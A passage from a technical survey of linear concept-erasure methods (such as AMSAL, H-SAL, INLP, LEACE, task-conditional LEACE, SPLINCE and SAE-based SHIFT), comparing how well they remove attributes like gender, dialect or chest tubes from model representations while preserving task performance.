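| FastText | Word list | 0.76, 0.12 | 0.74, 0.10 |
| FastText | Reference labels | 0.76, 0.12 | 0.74, 0.09 |

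With BERT, 85% of the guesses were right, and they worked about as well as the reference labels. The wrong guesses did little harm, probably because gender was such a prominent division that most errors fell near its boundary. K-means, an ordinary clustering algorithm, matched the reference labels for 100% of the biographies. SAL barely reduced the gap with any set of labels, so the comparison after INLP is more informative.

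With FastText, only about 55% of the guesses were right, where chance is about 50%. Erasing the directions that AMSAL found lowered accuracy more than erasing with the reference labels did, and it narrowed the gap much less. After INLP, the gap was slightly larger than before.

The word list in the table contains words stereotypically associated with men or women. Shao and colleagues labelled each biography by its overlap with the list, and the resulting eraser matched the one fitted to reference labels almost exactly. Because the reference labels came from a similar list, the experiment shows only that one word list can replace another, not that it can replace true labels. Checking whether either list matches the gender that people would report requires asking them.

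A smaller test used tweets from 817 people who had reported their age and gender in a survey. AMSAL reduced the differences between groups in the spread of a sentiment model's errors, from 0.011 to 0.002 for gender and from 0.031 to 0.026 for age. Erasing with true labels reduced them to 0.003 and 0.029. These results are encouraging, but the differences were small to begin with.

### When the guesses find the task

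AMSAL failed on the DIAL tweets, where the task was to predict sentiment and the attribute to remove was race, labeled by dialect. Half the tweets were positive, and the two dialect groups were the same size. Accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.52, close to chance, and the TPR gap rose from 0.14 to 0.17. SAL, which used the dialect labels, kept accuracy at 0.76 and reduced the gap to 0.11.

AMSAL failed because its guesses matched the dialect labels for only 55–59% of tweets but matched sentiment for 74–76%. It had sorted the tweets into positive and negative and erased the difference between them.

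Suppose, for example, that four equally large groups of tweets have the coordinates (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), where the first coordinate is sentiment and the second is race. If AMSAL starts from a split by race, the direction of greatest covariance is the second coordinate, and the next round gives the same split. If it starts from a split by sentiment, that split also stays the same. But the average distance from zero is 1 along the first coordinate and 0.5 along the second, so when AMSAL compares its runs, it keeps the split by sentiment.

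Shao and colleagues also tried choosing between assignments using true labels for 20% of the examples. In the small example, this would select the split by race. On the DIAL tweets, accuracy still fell to 0.57 and the gap rose to 0.29. The labels could only select from finished assignments, and presumably none of those split the tweets by dialect. Also, 20% of the 30,000 examples is 6,000 labels, and anyone with that many could fit an eraser to them directly.

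Knowing the population shares helps more when they differ from the shares of the task's classes. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80% of the tweets in one sentiment class and the dialects still evenly split, so dividing the tweets by sentiment would no longer satisfy the size limits. They report that AMSAL then distinguished race from sentiment quite consistently. The gap fell from 0.06 to 0.04, but the F1 score for sentiment (a measure of accuracy that weights both classes equally) fell from 0.66 to 0.49. That is still close to the 0.44 from always guessing the larger class, whereas SAL with dialect labels kept 0.65.

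Shao and colleagues recommend checking whether the guessed groups match the task's classes before erasing anything. This check requires task labels, which are usually available, but no labels for the concept. It would have prevented this erasure, because the guessed groups had a 74–76% match with sentiment. A low match is less informative, because the guessed groups may reflect a third attribute, such as topic.

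### Erasing what a person's profile reveals

H-SAL, from the 2026 study by Shao and colleagues, replaces the attribute label with text that people write about themselves. On Stack Exchange, many users fill in an "About Me" field, which may mention a job, a university or a home town. H-SAL encodes this text as a vector h and computes its cross-covariance with the representation x of the user's answer:

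$$\Omega=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\,h_i^{\top}.$$

It then projects away the k directions of x that covary most strongly with h, with k set to 50 in the main experiments. This single erasure is meant to cover gender, country, reputation and anything else that shows up in both profiles and answers.

If x and h were independent within each class of a single attribute, their shared directions would be exactly those of the attribute, as with class-conditional noise. A two-class attribute would give one direction and a five-class attribute at most four. On Stack Exchange, however, the singular values of Ω decline gradually over many directions. The same person wrote both texts, so they probably also share subject matter, expertise and style.

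Shao and colleagues support the method with a result about chains of correlations. If the representation correlates with the profile at a, the profile correlates with the attribute at b, and all the correlations are non-negative, then the representation and the attribute must correlate at least at

$$\max\big\{0,\;ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\big\}.$$

If a profile has a correlation of 0.9 with both the representation and the attribute, then the representation and the attribute have a correlation of at least 0.62. If both correlations are 0.7, the third need not be positive. Even when the bound guarantees that the attribute is present in the representation, erasing the profile's directions may not remove it.

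For that, an upper limit on what remains would be more useful. Suppose a linear prediction from the profile explains a share R² of the attribute's variance, and an eraser removes all covariance between x and h. Any linear score s computed from the erased representation is uncorrelated with that prediction, so it can correlate only with the unexplained part of the attribute:

$$|\mathrm{Corr}(s,Z)|\le\sqrt{1-R^2}.$$

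To guarantee a correlation below 0.1, the profile would have to explain 99% of the variance. Probes predicted gender from the profile vectors with 62–75% accuracy, which is far too low for that guarantee. The remaining correlation may be much smaller than the limit, but only a test with labels can show this.

### Comparing profiles with explicit labels

Shao and colleagues compared H-SAL with SAL fitted to explicit labels on the task of predicting whether an answer is helpful, using four Stack Exchange communities and five attributes. They averaged the results over BERT and two larger language models, and split the data so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets. Gaps and accuracies are in percentage points. For attributes with more than two classes, the gap is twice the standard deviation of the groups' true positive rates.

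H-SAL had a smaller TPR gap than explicit labels in 13 of the 20 comparisons and a larger one in five, and the two methods tied in the other two. One of its clearest successes was country on Stack Overflow, where it cut the gap from 11.5 points to 2.0, compared with 3.4 for explicit labels. One of its clearest failures was engagement (how active a user is) on the English-language site, where it cut the gap from 9.6 points to 6.5, compared with 3.6 for explicit labels.

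The comparison favours H-SAL in one respect. H-SAL removed 50 directions, while SAL removed only as many as the attribute had classes: two for gender, reputation and engagement, and five for country and for clusters of display names. Shao and colleagues also report results for H-SAL with five directions, which allow a fairer comparison:

| Attributes | Directions removed by SAL | Smaller gap with H-SAL, k = 50 | Smaller gap with H-SAL, k = 5 |
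|---|---|---|---|
| Country, display name | 5 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Gender, reputation, engagement | 2 | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

For country and display name, H-SAL kept most of its advantage over SAL when both methods removed five directions. For the two-class attributes, SAL with explicit labels did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, including all eight for reputation and engagement, even though it removed fewer directions.

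Label quality may explain part of this pattern. The site records reputation and engagement as numbers, so their labels are accurate. Country labels come from whatever users typed into the location field, and gender labels come from display names. The display-name groups are clusters of name embeddings with no agreed meaning. A profile may well contain better information than a noisy label, but for these three attributes, the gap that H-SAL reduces is also measured between proxy groups.

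Erasing more directions also lowers accuracy. With 50 directions, H-SAL was less accurate than SAL in all 20 comparisons, and its accuracy was 0.7 to 3.9 points lower than with no erasure. The task was already hard, so these losses are larger than they look. On the Mathematics site, in the test for country, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 57.1%. Chance is 50%, so the classifier lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. The gap between countries fell from 9.7 to 4.2 points, but any eraser that made the predictions less informative would cause some of that drop, since a classifier that ignored its input would have no gap.

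Shao and colleagues therefore included a control that removed 50 random directions. It usually changed the gaps only slightly, which is good evidence that H-SAL's directions matter. The exception was the English site, the smallest of the four, where the control reduced the country gap to 9.2 points, compared with 9.4 for H-SAL and 9.8 for SAL. It also reduced that site's engagement gap from 9.6 to 7.6, about two-thirds of H-SAL's improvement. Differences of about a point on this site are probably noise.

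Shao and colleagues report helpfulness accuracy and TPR gaps, but neither measures whether the attribute can still be predicted from the erased representations. They report no accuracy for an attacker trained to predict it. Their results show that H-SAL makes one classifier's errors more even across groups, which is weaker than showing that it erases the attribute.

### How a rich proxy can delete everything

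H-SAL stops after a fixed number of directions because removing every direction that covaries with a profile could leave nothing. The condition in *LEACE* requires a linear eraser to send every column of the cross-covariance matrix to zero. These columns span one direction for a two-class label, but they can span 300 of BERT's 768 dimensions when each name is represented by a vector of 300 numbers. If the proxy also has 768 numbers, they can span the whole space, and LEACE then replaces every representation with the overall mean.

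Exact LEACE can delete the entire representation even if the proxy is irrelevant, because unrelated vectors almost always have some chance correlation in a finite sample. If the profiles were shuffled among several thousand users, the covariance matrix between representations and profiles would almost certainly still have full rank, so exact LEACE would still delete everything.

*Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the representation has four independent factors. The proxy vector contains an exact copy of the first factor and noisy copies of the others, with correlations of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. Exact LEACE deletes all four factors, including the two with correlations of only 0.3.

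Their remedy is to whiten both vectors and remove only the directions whose correlation exceeds a threshold. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 removes the first two factors in the example and keeps the other two intact. Whitening matters because SAL and H-SAL rank directions by covariance, which depends on variance as well as correlation. Suppose the concept has a correlation of 0.9 with the proxy but a variance of only 0.01 in both vectors, while topic has a correlation of 0.3 and a variance of 1. The covariances are 0.009 and 0.3, so H-SAL would remove topic first, whereas a ranking by correlation would start with the concept.

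Tello Ayala and colleagues designed the method to find out what a medical model has learned beyond the features that experts use, so they wanted to keep weakly shared information. Someone erasing a concept may want to remove that information too. If the concept is one of the factors with a correlation of 0.3, the threshold prevents its removal. The removal is also only linear. In a test with synthetic images, linear probes recovered 5% of the variance of the strongly shared factor after removal, but quadratic probes recovered 82%.

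Directions whose correlation is no higher than it is after shuffling the profiles are probably noise and should stay. Above that level, it's impossible to tell from the size of a correlation whether a direction encodes gender or an interest in programming. The number of directions to erase, k, has to be chosen on a sample with true labels, by increasing k until an attacker can no longer predict the concept and checking at each step how much task performance has dropped. Shao and colleagues found that erasing 24 directions often gave a good balance on Stack Exchange, but they judged this by TPR gaps.

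### When to use which

For a single two-class concept, individual labels are usually better, even if they contain errors. The results for reputation and engagement suggest that a profile is a poor substitute for accurate labels.

Names are most useful to an organisation that controls the final classifier and wants to narrow gaps in its decisions. The covariance penalty is easy to add and needs no names after training, but the results on real biographies suggest that the improvement may be small. Anyone who shares the representation with others needs an eraser and should combine names with other signals of the same concept.

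A profile makes sense when several attributes matter at once, nobody has labels for them, and losing a few points of task accuracy is acceptable. It is a bad choice if the profile and the task depend on the same information. For example, an eraser fitted to job applicants' profiles would probably remove much of what the classifier needs to predict their occupations.

Population shares are worth trying only if the concept is likely to be the most prominent division in the data. Running k-means first is a quick way to check this. If the clusters have the expected sizes, don't match the task's classes, and agree with a few dozen true labels, the guessed labels may be good enough to fit an eraser.

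If none of this information is available, one can change how the task model is trained. In *BLIND*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) trained a second classifier to predict, from the task model's representations, whether that model would get each example right. They gave less weight to examples where this prediction was confident and correct, on the theory that the model was relying on a simple shortcut there. On the DIAL tweets, this reduced BERT's TPR gap from 0.267 to 0.240. When they instead reweighted examples by how easily a classifier could predict the dialect label, the gap fell to 0.124 with the same accuracy. On the biographies, the version without labels left BERT's gap unchanged and lowered accuracy by almost 4 points.

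## When the concept is correlated with the task

In the biographies from *Bias in Bios*, most surgeons are men, so the average biography of a man has slightly more to do with surgery than the average biography of a woman. A linear eraser removes the whole difference between the two averages, so even with perfect gender labels it removes some information about surgery, which the occupation classifier needs. A proxy label can make this worse if its errors are correlated with the task, because the label may then correlate with the task more strongly than the concept does.

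### Why a probe for the concept uses task features

INLP and adversarial training both rely on a trained probe to find the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe for gender can use features of someone's profession even when the gender features alone classify everyone correctly.

The proof assumes that some coordinates of the representation encode only the concept and the others encode only the task. The probe is a maximum-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if a line can separate the classes and training continues long enough. A clean probe uses only the concept coordinates, and the examples nearest to its boundary are its margin points. If the task coordinates also separate these points by concept,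 some other probe has a larger margin than the clean one.

For example, suppose there is one coordinate of each kind. The margin points lie at a distance of 1 from the clean boundary, and their task coordinate is 0.5 in the direction that goes with their concept class. Tilting the probe by an angle θ changes their distance from the boundary to

$$\cos\theta+0.5\,\sin\theta .$$

For a small angle θ, the first term falls by about θ²/2 while the second rises by about 0.5θ, so the margin grows. The other examples started further from the boundary, so a small tilt does not bring them too close. If none of them becomes closer than the margin points, the margin peaks at 1.12, when the probe gives the concept coordinate half the weight of the task coordinate. Only the margin points affect this result, so the probe can tilt even if the concept and the task barely correlate across the whole dataset.

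### What the tilted probe does to the representation

INLP would now project out the direction (2, 1), the same direction that wrong labels produced in the earlier two-coordinate example. Every label is correct this time, but the projection still mixes gender into the profession coordinate, and Kumar and colleagues prove that later projections can't separate the two. A profession classifier that used only the profession coordinate, and so ignored gender, starts to depend on gender after the first round. If a probe used only task features, the first projection would damage those features and leave the concept untouched.

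Each further round of projection shortens every vector that has a component in the new probe's direction. If no new direction is a combination of earlier ones, every representation eventually becomes zero. With two coordinates, this takes two rounds.

Adversarial training has a similar problem. Kumar and colleagues consider a frozen encoder followed by a trainable linear layer, whose output goes to both the task classifier and the adversary. They prove that a layer that still depends on the concept can give the adversary the same accuracy as a clean layer while giving the task classifier a larger margin. The reason is again the tilt, with task and concept swapped. The layer that keeps the concept therefore does better on the task loss and, under further assumptions about the margin points, on the combined training objective.

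### Testing erasers on classifiers that ignore the concept

To test these predictions without the simplifying assumptions, Kumar and colleagues trained task classifiers on examples that all had the same concept value, so the classifiers had no reason to use the concept. Erasing it should therefore not change what they predict. They then ran INLP on datasets with different values of κ, the share of examples whose task and concept labels agree. A κ of 0.5 means no correlation.

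One task was to decide whether the second sentence of a pair from the MultiNLI dataset contradicts the first. The concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never", which are more common in contradictions. INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing at every κ above 0.5. On two Twitter tasks, where the concepts were gender and race (labelled by dialect), accuracy fell below 60%. The task classifiers stayed frozen while INLP edited their input, so retraining them might have recovered some of the accuracy lost early on.

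Stopping the erasure early is not a reliable fix. In a synthetic dataset, the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length, which the researchers could change directly. At a κ of 0.8, task accuracy began to drop at about the seventh projection. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the erasure.

In real text, it is rarely possible to change the concept and nothing else. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose a spuriousness score, based on the minority groups in which the usual correlation breaks, such as contradictions without negation words:

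$$\psi(f)=\left|\,1-\frac{\text{accuracy of } f \text{ on the minority groups}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on the minority groups}}\,\right| .$$

The clean classifier is again one trained on a single value of the concept. If its accuracy on the minority groups is 80% and f's is 60%, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic data, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of changing sentence length.

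Adversarial training lowered the score on MultiNLI but left it well above zero, and did not significantly reduce it on the other three datasets. When Kumar and colleagues applied adversarial training to a clean classifier, the classifier became dependent on the concept.

After adversarial training on MultiNLI, probes still predicted negation above chance, and they were more accurate at higher κ, the fraction of examples where the concept and task labels agree. Some of this accuracy is unavoidable, because a representation that predicts the task perfectly also predicts the concept with accuracy κ. So a probe's accuracy alone can't show whether the representation still contains the concept's own features.

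### How much of the critique applies to LEACE

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that all probe-based methods will fail in similar ways. LEACE doesn't train a probe. It uses the class means, to which every example contributes equally, so the margin points have no special influence. It also removes at most one direction for a two-class concept, so it can't shrink the representation to zero through repeated projections.

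*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) tested this difference. Amnesic probing removes a property from a model and treats a drop in performance as evidence that the model used that property. The paper removed grammatical properties from BERT, which predicted words with 94.1% accuracy before erasure, and compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

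| Property (classes) | Eraser | Projections | Accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic role (41) | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech (45) | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random removal, so the damage is not evidence that BERT uses those properties. LEACE always did more damage than random removal. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct grammatical labels back to the edited vectors, accuracy rose to about 97% with LEACE and to between 87% and 97% with INLP.

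LEACE can still remove task information along with the concept, because a correlation between the two puts task information into the class means. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, note that existing erasers often degrade useful information when they remove an unwanted concept. A random-direction control would not reveal this loss, because random directions rarely align with the task.

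### Two parts of the covariance

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, work out how much of the erased direction belongs to the task. Let q be the share of examples with Y = 1. For each task class y, let μ_y be the mean representation, ρ_y the share of examples with the concept, and c_y the covariance between X and Z within the class. The law of total covariance gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=\underbrace{(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1}_{\text{within task classes}}+\underbrace{q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)}_{\text{through the task}} .$$

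The second part points from one task class to the other. It is zero only if the concept is equally common in both classes or the classes have the same mean.

Their main example is CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The hospital might want to share representations of these images so others can train classifiers for pneumothorax, a leak of air that can collapse a lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, which is visible in the image, so the representations may reveal that a patient has had invasive treatment. Pneumothorax appears in 3,196 images, a tube in 1,423, and both in 1,253. A tube therefore appears in 39% of the images with pneumothorax but only 1% of the others.

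With these counts, and with δ_y as the difference between the mean representations with and without a tube within one diagnosis, the equation becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=0.040\,\delta_1+0.009\,\delta_0+0.053\,(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

More than half of the weight is on the difference between the diagnoses, so an eraser for chest tubes would also remove much of the information about pneumothorax.

### Why no eraser can satisfy both conditions

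Linear guardedness is a global condition because it compares all examples with the concept to all examples without it. One could instead require that no linear classifier predict the concept among examples with the same task label. He et al. prove that an erased representation can't meet both conditions if the concept and the task are associated and a linear classifier can still predict the task from the representation.

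The proof applies the equation above to the erased representation. Global guardedness makes the left side zero. Within-task guardedness makes c₀ and c₁ zero. What remains is

$$0=q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

Suppose the concept Z is more common in one task class than in the other. Linearly erasing Z both overall and within each task class then forces the class means μ₁ and μ₀ to be equal, so no linear classifier can predict the task Y. The same conflict applies to perfect nonlinear erasers. If the erased representation is independent of Z overall but still informative about Y, it can't also be independent of Z within each task class.

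LEACE resolves the conflict by distorting the task scores. For example, a linear pneumothorax score might separate ill from healthy patients by the same amount d whether or not they have a tube. Pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The difference, which He and colleagues call β, is 0.77, so images with a tube would score 0.77d higher on average. Global guardedness requires equal averages, so the eraser must lower the scores of all images with a tube by 0.77d relative to the rest. A patient with a pneumothorax and a tube then scores only 0.23d above a healthy patient without a tube.

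If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance in all four groups, the AUC for telling these two apart is

$$\Phi\big((1-\beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{same}})\big),$$

where AUC_same is the AUC among images with the same tube status and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an AUC_same of 0.90 and a β of 0.5, the AUC falls to 0.74. The opposite comparison, between untreated pneumothorax and healthy chests with tubes, becomes easier, but such pairs are rarer.

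### Erasing within task classes

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, which removes only the within-task part of the covariance:

$$r_{\text{TC}}(x)=x-W^{+}P_{C}\,W\,(x-E[X]).$$

This is the LEACE formula with a different projection. P_C projects onto the directions Wc₀ and Wc₁, so TC-LEACE removes at most two directions where LEACE removes one. Existing LEACE software can fit it using two label columns, one for each task class. Each example has Z minus the average Z of its task class in the column for that class, and zero in the other column. Fitting requires examples labelled for both the task and the concept, but the fitted eraser applies the same map to every new example and needs no labels.

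On the fitting data, no linear classifier can then predict the concept among examples with the same task label. Across the whole dataset, the concept remains predictable to the extent that the task predicts it:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X',Z)=(\rho_1-\rho_0)\,\mathrm{Cov}(X',Y),$$

where X′ is the erased representation. A linear probe for the concept will therefore score above chance, and this is intended.

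### Measuring leakage within task classes

Anyone who knows that a patient has a pneumothorax can guess that a tube is likely without seeing the image. He and colleagues call this imputation. Guessing from the diagnosis alone gives an AUC of ½ + |β|/2, which is 0.886 for the radiographs. They count as leakage only what the representation adds to that guess, and they measure it with the conditional AUROC (AUROC is a longer name for AUC):

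$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{cond}}=\sum_{y} v_y\,\mathrm{AUC}(s;Z\mid Y=y),\qquad v_y\propto n_{y1}\,n_{y0}.$$

Here s is the attacker's score, and n_y1 and n_y0 count the examples in task class y with and without the concept. The attacker receives the true task label as an extra input. The measure compares only examples with the same task label, so imputation contributes nothing, and a score based on the diagnosis alone gets 0.5. The average can be 0.5 even when there is leakage in one class, so each class should be checked separately.

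After LEACE, the radiograph representations still revealed which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube, with a conditional AUROC of 0.771 (95% interval 0.744–0.797). Two common audits, both computed over the whole population, would have missed this. The first trains a linear probe on the data used to fit the eraser and checks that it scores 0.5, which LEACE guarantees by construction. The second compares an attacker's AUC with the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give. The best attacker reached 0.804 on new patients, which would have indicated no leakage.

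The second audit does not detect the leak because it mostly compares patients with different diagnoses. Each comparison pairs an image with a tube and an image without one, and only about 20% of these pairs share a diagnosis. LEACE disrupts the ranking of the other 80%, which lowers the overall AUC even though the attacker can still rank many of the same-diagnosis pairs correctly.

### Results on chest radiographs

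The main tests used RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on chest radiographs. All figures are AUCs on new patients.

| Test | Before erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, conditional AUROC | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, conditional AUROC, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
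| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Treated pneumothorax against healthy chest without tube, linear | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |

TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the performance loss that LEACE caused in the linear pneumothorax classifier, with almost the same conditional leakage. An audit of all patients would have wrongly ranked LEACE above TC-LEACE. The drop from 0.949 to 0.614 is the forced shift described above. In a clinic, it would mean missing a collapsed lung because the patient had already received treatment for it. A neural network lost little performance with either eraser, so LEACE had hidden the diagnosis from linear classifiers without removing it.

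Neither eraser gave good privacy. At a conditional AUROC of 0.77, an attacker can still easily guess whether an image shows a tube, and the general pattern was the same with two other encoders. Part of the remaining leakage comes from small samples, because only about 100 fitting images showed a tube without pneumothorax, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE on the same images they released, a linear attacker's AUROC fell to about chance within both diagnoses (0.502 and 0.483), but a neural network still reached 0.655.

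They also tested a method other researchers had proposed for medical images, which subtracts the average difference between the two groups from each image according to its tube label. It raised a neural network's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. The average difference includes the difference between diagnoses, so subtracting it moves images with tubes too far and makes them stand out among patients with the same diagnosis.

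### Results on 85 pairs of facial attributes

One hospital dataset has only one value of β, so He and colleagues repeated the tests on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. They used four image encoders and 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept. The most strongly associated pair was smiling and high cheekbones, with a β of 0.684.

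After LEACE, the conditional AUROC averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the encoder. Most of the pairs are only weakly associated, so these values mainly reflect a general failure of linear erasure. The theory predicts only a smaller part of the leakage. For one encoder, a linear attacker who knew the task label reached 0.579 on average and 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

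The benefit of TC-LEACE also depended on the strength of the association. In that strongest third, it avoided about two-thirds of the task loss that the forced shift caused for linear classifiers. In the middle third it made almost no difference, and in the weakest third it was very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes an extra direction. The average improvement over all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. TC-LEACE had slightly lower conditional leakage in every third.

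The formula above uses only β and AUCs measured before erasure, and it estimated the part of the loss due to global erasure to within 0.003 on average. For the radiographs, it predicted a loss of 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128.

### SPLINCE

Holstege and colleagues designed SPLINCE to achieve global linear guardedness without changing the representation's covariance with the task label. This is possible unless the representation's covariances with the task and with the concept point in the same direction.

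Suppose that in two whitened coordinates the concept's covariance points along (1, 0) and the task's along (0.6, 0.8). LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero and returns (0, x₂), so the task covariance shrinks to (0, 0.8). SPLINCE also discards x₁, but it returns (0.75x₂, x₂), which restores the task covariance of (0.6, 0.8). This projection is called oblique because it moves points onto the remaining subspace at a slant instead of perpendicularly.

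Both outputs contain only x₂, so they carry the same information. Holstege and colleagues prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularisation makes the same predictions after either eraser. SPLINCE helps when nobody will retrain the classifier, for example when the edited vector goes back into a language model. It can also help when regularisation penalises large weights, because the task signal is larger in its output. On the radiographs, He and colleagues found that the AUC of retrained linear classifiers and attackers differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods.

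SPLINCE can't provide both global and within-task guardedness when the concept is correlated with the task. It sets the covariance between the representation and the concept to zero but preserves the difference between the task-class means, μ₁ − μ₀, so the representation must still covary with the concept within at least one task class.

Another approach is to separate the concept from the task before erasing. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) train a transformation that makes the two rely less on shared information, then apply an existing eraser. This raised worst-group accuracy by about 22 points on average across their datasets and erasers, with similar concept leakage. But if the eraser achieves global linear guardedness, the same proof applies to its output.

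### Choosing between global and within-task erasure

Whether to erase a concept within each task class depends on whether people may infer the concept from the task label. A hospital that shares images for diagnosing pneumothorax has already accepted that a diagnosis makes a chest tube more likely, so it should erase tube information within each diagnosis. Similarly, a true positive rate (TPR) gap compares men and women in the same profession, so closing it calls for erasing gender within each profession. With 28 professions, this would remove up to 28 directions and require enough men and women in each profession.

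Global erasure is the right target when the association must disappear, for example when a company wants to shortlist men and women at equal rates even if their qualifications differ in the data. It is also the only option when nobody knows what the task will be. The user then has to accept either a worse linear task classifier or leakage within task classes. Applying both erasers doesn't help, because together they remove the entire linear task signal.

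When the association is weak, LEACE is simpler and performs about as well. β measures the strength of the association. Pont and Garth directly measure how much the task depends on the same information by calculating the share of a task probe's advantage over a constant guess that disappears when LEACE removes the concept.

If a concept is strongly correlated with the task, researchers who erase it to test whether a model uses it should also erase it within task classes, because a global eraser can lower task performance even in a model that ignores the concept.

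### When the concept label is a proxy

Within-task erasure tolerates one kind of labelling error that global erasure does not. Let a_y and b_y be the proxy's false positive and false negative rates in task class y. Within that class, the earlier equation for noisy labels becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,A\mid Y=y)=(1-a_y-b_y)\,c_y+E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(X,A\mid Z,\,Y=y)\big].$$

If the errors depend only on the true concept and the task label, the last term is zero. TC-LEACE then removes the same directions as it would with true labels, even if the error rates differ greatly between task classes (as long as a_y + b_y is not 1 in either class).

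A global eraser goes wrong in this situation. Suppose half of a set of tweets are negative, half of the authors are Black, and race is unrelated to sentiment. A dialect model wrongly labels 40% of white authors' negative tweets as African-American English, misses 40% of Black authors' positive tweets, and makes no other errors. It then assigns the label to 70% of negative tweets and 30% of positive ones. If race has a covariance of 0.4 with the first of two whitened coordinates and sentiment has a covariance of 0.4 with the second, the proxy's covariance is

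$$0.6\,(0.4,\;0)+0.4\,(0,\;0.4)=(0.24,\;0.16).$$

LEACE would leave 55% of the covariance with race and remove some of the sentiment. TC-LEACE would remove the first coordinate exactly. AMSAL's guessed labels are an extreme case, since they split the tweets by sentiment instead of race. They may carry little information about race within each sentiment class, so even TC-LEACE may not work with them.

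Label errors that correlate with other features still change the estimated direction, and rare groups are especially vulnerable. Only 170 of the 16,041 radiographs without pneumothorax show a tube. If an automatic labeller wrongly found tubes in 1% of the rest, almost half of its positives in that group would be wrong. Random errors at that rate would roughly double the number of images needed to find the right direction. If the labeller instead mistook monitoring wires for tubes, the eraser would also remove information about wires, and adding more images would not fix this.

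Proxy labels also affect the measurements. When computed from them, β describes the association between the proxy and the task, and the conditional AUROC indicates whether an attacker can predict the proxy. The spuriousness score is sensitive to even a few random labeling errors. If 90% of examples belong to the majority groups and 5% of the concept labels are wrong, about a third of the examples labeled as minority belong to the majority.

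The true-label sample therefore has to include all four combinations of task and concept. A random sample of 500 radiographs would contain about four with a tube but no pneumothorax, too few for any test. As before, annotators can find more by oversampling images that the proxy marks as having a tube and reweighting the results. But the tubes that the proxy detects are probably the easier cases, so the sample also needs images that the proxy marks as having no tube.

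## Removing a concept without labels that isolate it

Erasing a concept within each task class requires examples of every combination of concept and task, which some datasets lack. Suppose the only biographies available are of male professors and female nurses. The gender labels are then identical to the profession labels. In the covariance equation from He and colleagues, the terms within each profession vanish because gender never varies there, which leaves

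$$\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)=q(1-q)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

LEACE would therefore remove the whole linear difference between nurses and professors, while TC-LEACE would remove nothing. More biographies of the same kind would not help.

One alternative is for a person to inspect a model's internal features and choose which ones to remove. Another is to train the network to store what it learns about the concept in parameters that someone can later delete. The second approach still needs some labelled examples, but it is useful when labels are scarce or noisy. It can't separate gender from profession in this dataset, because confining what the network learns from the women's biographies to those parameters would also confine what it learns about nursing.

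### Sparse autoencoders

Individual numbers in a representation rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the representation as a sum of directions that are often easier to interpret:

$$x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+b+\varepsilon(x).$$

Each direction v_i is called a feature, and f_i(x) measures how strongly it is active. The term b is the same for every input, and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training requires no labels and minimises this error plus a penalty that keeps most activations at zero.

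In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The SAEs had 64 times as many features as the representation has dimensions, but the error term, which is the part of the representation they fail to reconstruct, still accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Researchers cannot inspect or remove information in that term by choosing features.

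### SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used these features to remove gender from a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses. Their method, Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), works as follows:

1. Estimate how setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's loss, and keep the features with large effects. This left 67.
2. Read the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and check which words the model finds more or less likely without it.
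3. Decide whether the feature is relevant to the task. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted language associated with women.
4. Set the irrelevant features to zero, which is called ablating them.
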